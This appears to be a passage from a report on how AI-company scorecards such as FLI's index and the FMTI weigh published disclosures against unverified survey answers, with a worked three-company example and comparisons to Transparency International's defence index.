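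California's new law may also have prompted Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy. The law, which includes rules on whistleblowing, took effect two weeks after the policy was published. Anthropic had supported the law and must have been preparing for it. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) nevertheless describes Anthropic as the first AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal.

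Answering the survey was not enough to make other companies publish. Google DeepMind and xAI also answered the whistleblowing questions for the winter edition, but AIWI listed both among the companies that had not published a full policy. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), xAI had already answered all 16 questions for the summer edition. xAI told FLI that its policy was private, gave no reason, and then stopped answering the survey in 2026.

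The survey may have had more influence on what the policies contain. For the winter 2025 edition, OpenAI told FLI that its policy set no deadlines for acknowledging a report or telling the employee the outcome. By summer 2026 OpenAI had apparently added both deadlines, since FLI gave it full marks for them. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI updated its policy after similar steps by Anthropic, and that the update could put pressure on other companies. FLI's survey had asked about such deadlines, but OpenAI may have taken them from the European Union's whistleblowing directive, which sets the same ones.

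### Documents written for the rater

One objection to public-only scoring is that it rewards companies for writing what the rater wants to read. Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers had become longer over the years and addressed more directly the details needed to earn a point. They attribute this partly to their own instructions and sample answers. Companies also write with regulators in mind. Google, for example, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, and the European Union's code of practice for AI models lists the same risk.

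A document written for a rater can still be useful. Anthropic's public whistleblowing policy covers only suspected breaches of its safety framework, while unpublished policies cover other misconduct. FLI gives up to 10 points for protecting employees who report safety framework breaches. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose this scope to please FLI, but even if it did, its employees can now hold the company to a public promise. They also know that anonymous reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and that reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president.

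This defence works less well when a company can earn credit by changing only its wording, such as by writing that it has a "robust process" for reporting concerns without changing the process. Releasing a model's weights is much harder to fake, and a seven-day deadline at least lets employees tell when the company has broken its promise. How much a public-only rating encourages empty documents therefore depends a lot on its indicators.

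### Criticism of companies that publish

Companies that publish more give critics more to examine. Transformer criticised OpenAI's whistleblowing policy for being quite general and for sending reports through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company. It could not examine Google's and Meta's policies because neither company had published one. The Future of Life Institute found that, of the nine companies it assessed, only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their deployed models, so critics could fault only those two for leaving something out of the published text or failing to update it.

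Criticism of this kind gives companies a reason not to publish, and a company's lawyers may well conclude that silence is safer. But companies also get credit for being candid. In July 2025 FLI ranked OpenAI second, ahead of Google DeepMind, and listed its published whistleblowing policy first among the strengths that distinguished it. Criticism can also help a company improve. OpenAI's policy had no deadlines when Transformer's article appeared and has them now, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether critics contributed to the change.

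The credit may not fully make up for the criticism, because a journalist is more likely to quote an admitted weakness than a good mark for admitting it. A rater can make this fairer by describing what silent companies withhold as prominently as what candid ones reveal. AIWI's campaign does this by naming the companies that have not published their policies and urging their employees to ask why. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one company, which he did not name, had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. That response suggests the company expected some people to hold its silence against it.

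## Scoring rules that combine both kinds of evidence

A rater who accepts both public documents and survey answers must decide how much weight to give answers that nobody outside the company can confirm. This decision can reorder a ranking, as an invented example shows.

### Three companies under four rules

Suppose a rater scores three companies on ten indicators and gives one point for each practice a company has. Company A has eight of the practices. It has published four and truthfully reports the other four in the rater's survey. Company B has six. It has published all of them and declines the survey. Company C has four. It has published three and claims five more in the survey, but has only one of those five.

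| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices the company really has | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Score if only published practices count | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Score if the rater believes every answer | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Score if unpublished claims get half credit | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Score if unpublished claims count only once verified | 8 | 6 | 4 |

A rule that counts only public evidence ranks company B first, although company A has two more practices. Company A loses half its true score under this rule. It could regain those points by publishing, so the result is unfair mainly if it has a good reason for secrecy.

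If the rater believes every survey answer, C's four false claims lift it from last place to a tie with A, and B drops from first to last without changing anything. Answering the survey honestly would not have helped B, because it had no further practices to report.

Half credit gives A and B the same score, with C just behind. A loses two points for practices it does have, and C ends up 1.5 points above its true score. The rule still favours C, though less than full credit does.

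Counting just the verified claims gives every company its true score only if the rater can check all nine claims. If two of A's unpublished practices left no records for an outsider to inspect, A would score 6 and tie with B. The example also assumes that everything the companies publish is true, but xAI's missing model card for Grok 4 shows that this is not always so.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) notes in its summer 2026 edition that some people think external verification, rather than companies vouching for themselves, is needed more than ever. FLI cannot verify the companies' claims, so it has to choose among the other three rules or combine them.

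### Partial credit for unverified answers

The rater could also use a discount other than half. If each unverified claim earns a share w of a point, A scores 4 + 4w, B scores 6 and C scores 3 + 5w. A scores higher than B when w is above 0.5, and C ties with B when w reaches 0.6, so the companies are in the right order only when w is between 0.5 and 0.6.

A rater could try to set w to the share of unpublished claims that are true. In the example, this is five out of nine, or about 0.56, which gives A 6.2, B 6 and C 5.8. The order and the average score are right, but A's score is 1.8 points too low and C's is 1.8 points too high. The rater also wouldn't know the share without checking the claims. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an unchecked yes was true only 39% of the time when a public search had found nothing. A rater who set w to 0.4 based on that figure would put B first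 again, with A on 5.6.

Partial credit takes the rater almost no effort to apply, but a company can exploit it by claiming more. Company C could claim all seven practices it hasn't published, and at half credit it would then score 6.5 and beat both A and B.

Spot checks with a penalty would make false claims riskier. Suppose the rater checks one in five unpublished claims at random. If unverified claims earn half a point, a false claim earns that four times out of five, so a two-point penalty for each one caught would cancel the expected gain. If unverified claims earn full credit, the penalty would have to be four points. The rater would also need a rule for honest mistakes. If companies can withdraw a wrong answer without penalty after the rater asks about it, they risk little by making false claims.

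None of the four AI raters states a rule for giving unverified answers less credit. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave some of Google's unverified answers full marks, but one of its reviewers may believe an answer that another ignores. FLI acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgment and keeping the grading consistent.

Transparency International's *Defence Companies Index on Anti-Corruption and Corporate Transparency 2020 Methods Paper* (2021) describes a rating that gives half credit for a related reason. Most of its 56 questions are worth 0, 1 or 2 points. A company gets 1 point if its public information meets some of the standard but the supporting evidence is missing or too weak. The half credit applies only to published material, so anyone can check the evidence and argue for the second point.

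### Marking the source of every point

Readers who disagree with a rater's rule can apply their own if the rater labels every point with its source. If each point in the example were marked as published, claimed or verified, readers could calculate all four scores themselves.

Existing ratings do this only in part. Stelling and colleagues print the passages behind SaferAI's scores, but these passages all come from the companies' safety frameworks. FLI highlights survey answers in its grading sheets, but its reviewers grade whole domains, so readers can't tell how many points an answer was worth. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists which companies wrote their own reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) and which reports the FMTI team wrote, but the list doesn't show how many of IBM's 95 points rest on facts that were already public.

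To label a point correctly, the rater has to search to find out whether the company had already published the information. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that they switched to company reports partly to avoid this work. They also wanted to avoid overlooking information and to have companies state clearly what they disclose. Labelling every point would bring back some of the searching.

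The FMTI's instructions make it even harder to separate old information from new. According to Wan and colleagues, the team firmly encourages companies to give complete answers in the report instead of pointing to other documents. IBM, for example, listed its test results for seven kinds of harm, with scores between 0.81 and 0.87, when it could have referred to its technical report. Complete answers are convenient for readers, but this one doesn't show whether IBM had already published the figures.

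A company can also exploit the labels by putting an unsupported claim on its website shortly before the rater's cutoff date. The rater would then label the claim as public, which many readers would take as a sign of reliability. A second label showing who has checked the claim would help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, includes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels". In auditing, a level of assurance is how much confidence readers can place in the auditor's conclusion. A scorecard could similarly show whether a point rests on a box the company ticked, a document the rater has read or an audit of the company's records.

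SaferAI already gives some credit for outside checks. Stelling and colleagues argue that an auditor can hold a company to account even if the company has made no firm public commitments, and some of their criteria reward such auditing. A framework can also get full marks for evaluations the company leaves to third parties, if those evaluations are robust. But SaferAI scores what the framework says about outside checks before anyone knows the results. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well by promising an audit, then choose an auditor with too little expertise or independence.

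### Two scores side by side

A rater can also publish two scores, one based only on public information and one that also includes the company's private evidence. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, tried this with defence companies, which have commercial and military reasons for secrecy.

Transparency International UK's *Defence companies fail anti-corruption test* (2012) describes an index that places 129 companies in bands from A to F according to their public answers to 34 questions. The researchers also invited companies to show them internal evidence, and 34 did. The researchers read the documents, discussed them with each company, and published a second band, the one the company would get if it made the documents public.

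Under those bands, Company A in the example would move from D to B once the rater had seen its evidence. Company B would stay at C, and Company C would move from E to D. Readers could see both that Company A does more than Company B and that it publishes less. If the rater had accepted the survey answers without checking them, Companies A and C would both have moved up to B. A second score is therefore much more useful if the rater has read documents than if it has only collected answers.

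The companies that shared documents in 2012 were mostly those that already published a lot. An asterisk in the public results apparently marks these 34 companies. It appears beside 26 of the 44 companies in the top three bands, but only 8 of the 85 in the bottom three and none of the 47 in band F. The shared documents therefore added almost nothing about the companies on which the public had the least information.

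It also took a lot of work by the researchers, who had to read and discuss internal documents from 34 companies. Five peer reviewers helped check the assessments. Companies risked little by submitting documents, because Transparency International UK used the internal evidence to show how much a company's band would improve. A company could therefore select its best documents and advertise the higher band. Leading with the public band, as the press release did, limits how much companies gain from this.

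Transparency International's *Are defence companies doing enough to prevent corruption* praised the companies for their openness but said they should also publish the information. It defended the private review because it gave deep insight into the companies' actual systems, beyond what their websites described.

No known AI scorecard publishes two scores for each company. The FMTI's 2024 edition came closest, because its researchers recorded how much the new disclosures added. FLI could publish two grades if some of its reviewers worked without the survey answers.

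### Publication as a condition of credit

Transparency International still used internal information in its 2015 index but stopped for the 2020 edition, which covers 134 companies. In its methods paper, Transparency International calls this the most significant change to the index. It argues that publication opens anti-corruption programmes to public scrutiny, lets companies learn from one another, and gives customers and investors more confidence. It also argues that internal compliance programmes alone can't make the whole industry more accountable.

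Transparency International sends each company a draft assessment and invites it to comment and, where appropriate, change its public information. A company with a good unpublished policy can therefore publish it and get the points.

In the example, A could publish its other four practices after seeing its draft score of 4, and C could publish its one real addition. A, B and C would then score 8, 6 and 4, the same as if the rater had verified every claim. This works only if the rater insists on seeing the practice itself, such as the text of a policy or the results of a test. If the rater accepts a statement instead, C can put all five of its claims on its website and score 8. Even if the rater gave only half credit for C's four unsupported statements, C would tie with B on 6.

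The FMTI and FLI both publish the answers they score, so companies already get credit only for published answers. But both accept companies' statements, which outsiders may be unable to check.

The defence index relies on companies' own websites, so a company could also post a policy during the assessment and remove it once the results are out. A rater can guard against this by keeping a dated copy of every document it scores. The FMTI in effect does this by publishing the reports itself.

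The rater has to score companies again after they publish, and it goes without any evidence they will not publish. In the publish-or-confide model, a company stays silent if publishing would hurt it more than the credit would help. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge one such harm, that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but they reply that this exposure is part of the accountability safety frameworks are supposed to provide.

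Transparency International warns that readers can't compare the defence index's 2020 results with earlier ones, because the questions and aims changed along with the evidence rule. An AI rater could avoid this problem by applying both the old and new rules for one edition.

### Asking only what the public record can't settle

A shorter survey takes companies less time and leaves the rater with fewer unverified answers. The Future of Life Institute already uses its survey to fill gaps in public information, although companies answered some of its questions only with links to published documents.

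Wan and colleagues used six public indicators to compare companies with and without their own reports. A rater could leave out the questions these indicators cover, such as whether a company releases the code to train and run its model. It would still have to ask for the organisation chart of the staff who build the model, which only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed. A rater can also narrow the remaining questions. After talking to companies, the FMTI team now asks about the five largest sources of training data instead of every source.

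The rater has to finish its search before it sends the survey so that it knows which questions to drop. FLI sent its latest survey more than six weeks before it stopped collecting evidence. Searching first would lengthen the process, and the rater would still ask an unnecessary question if its search missed a document.

A shorter survey concentrates on practices for which a search has found nothing, and an unchecked "yes" about those practices deserves the least trust. Shortening the survey therefore doesn't make the remaining answers more reliable. A company might even leave a practice undocumented so that it can describe the practice more favourably in the survey.

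Tailoring the questions to each company would make this worse. In the example, the rater would ask B about four practices and C about seven, so the company that had published the least would get the most chances to earn points with unsupported claims. Asking all three companies the same questions is fairer, but B would then have to answer some questions already covered on its website.
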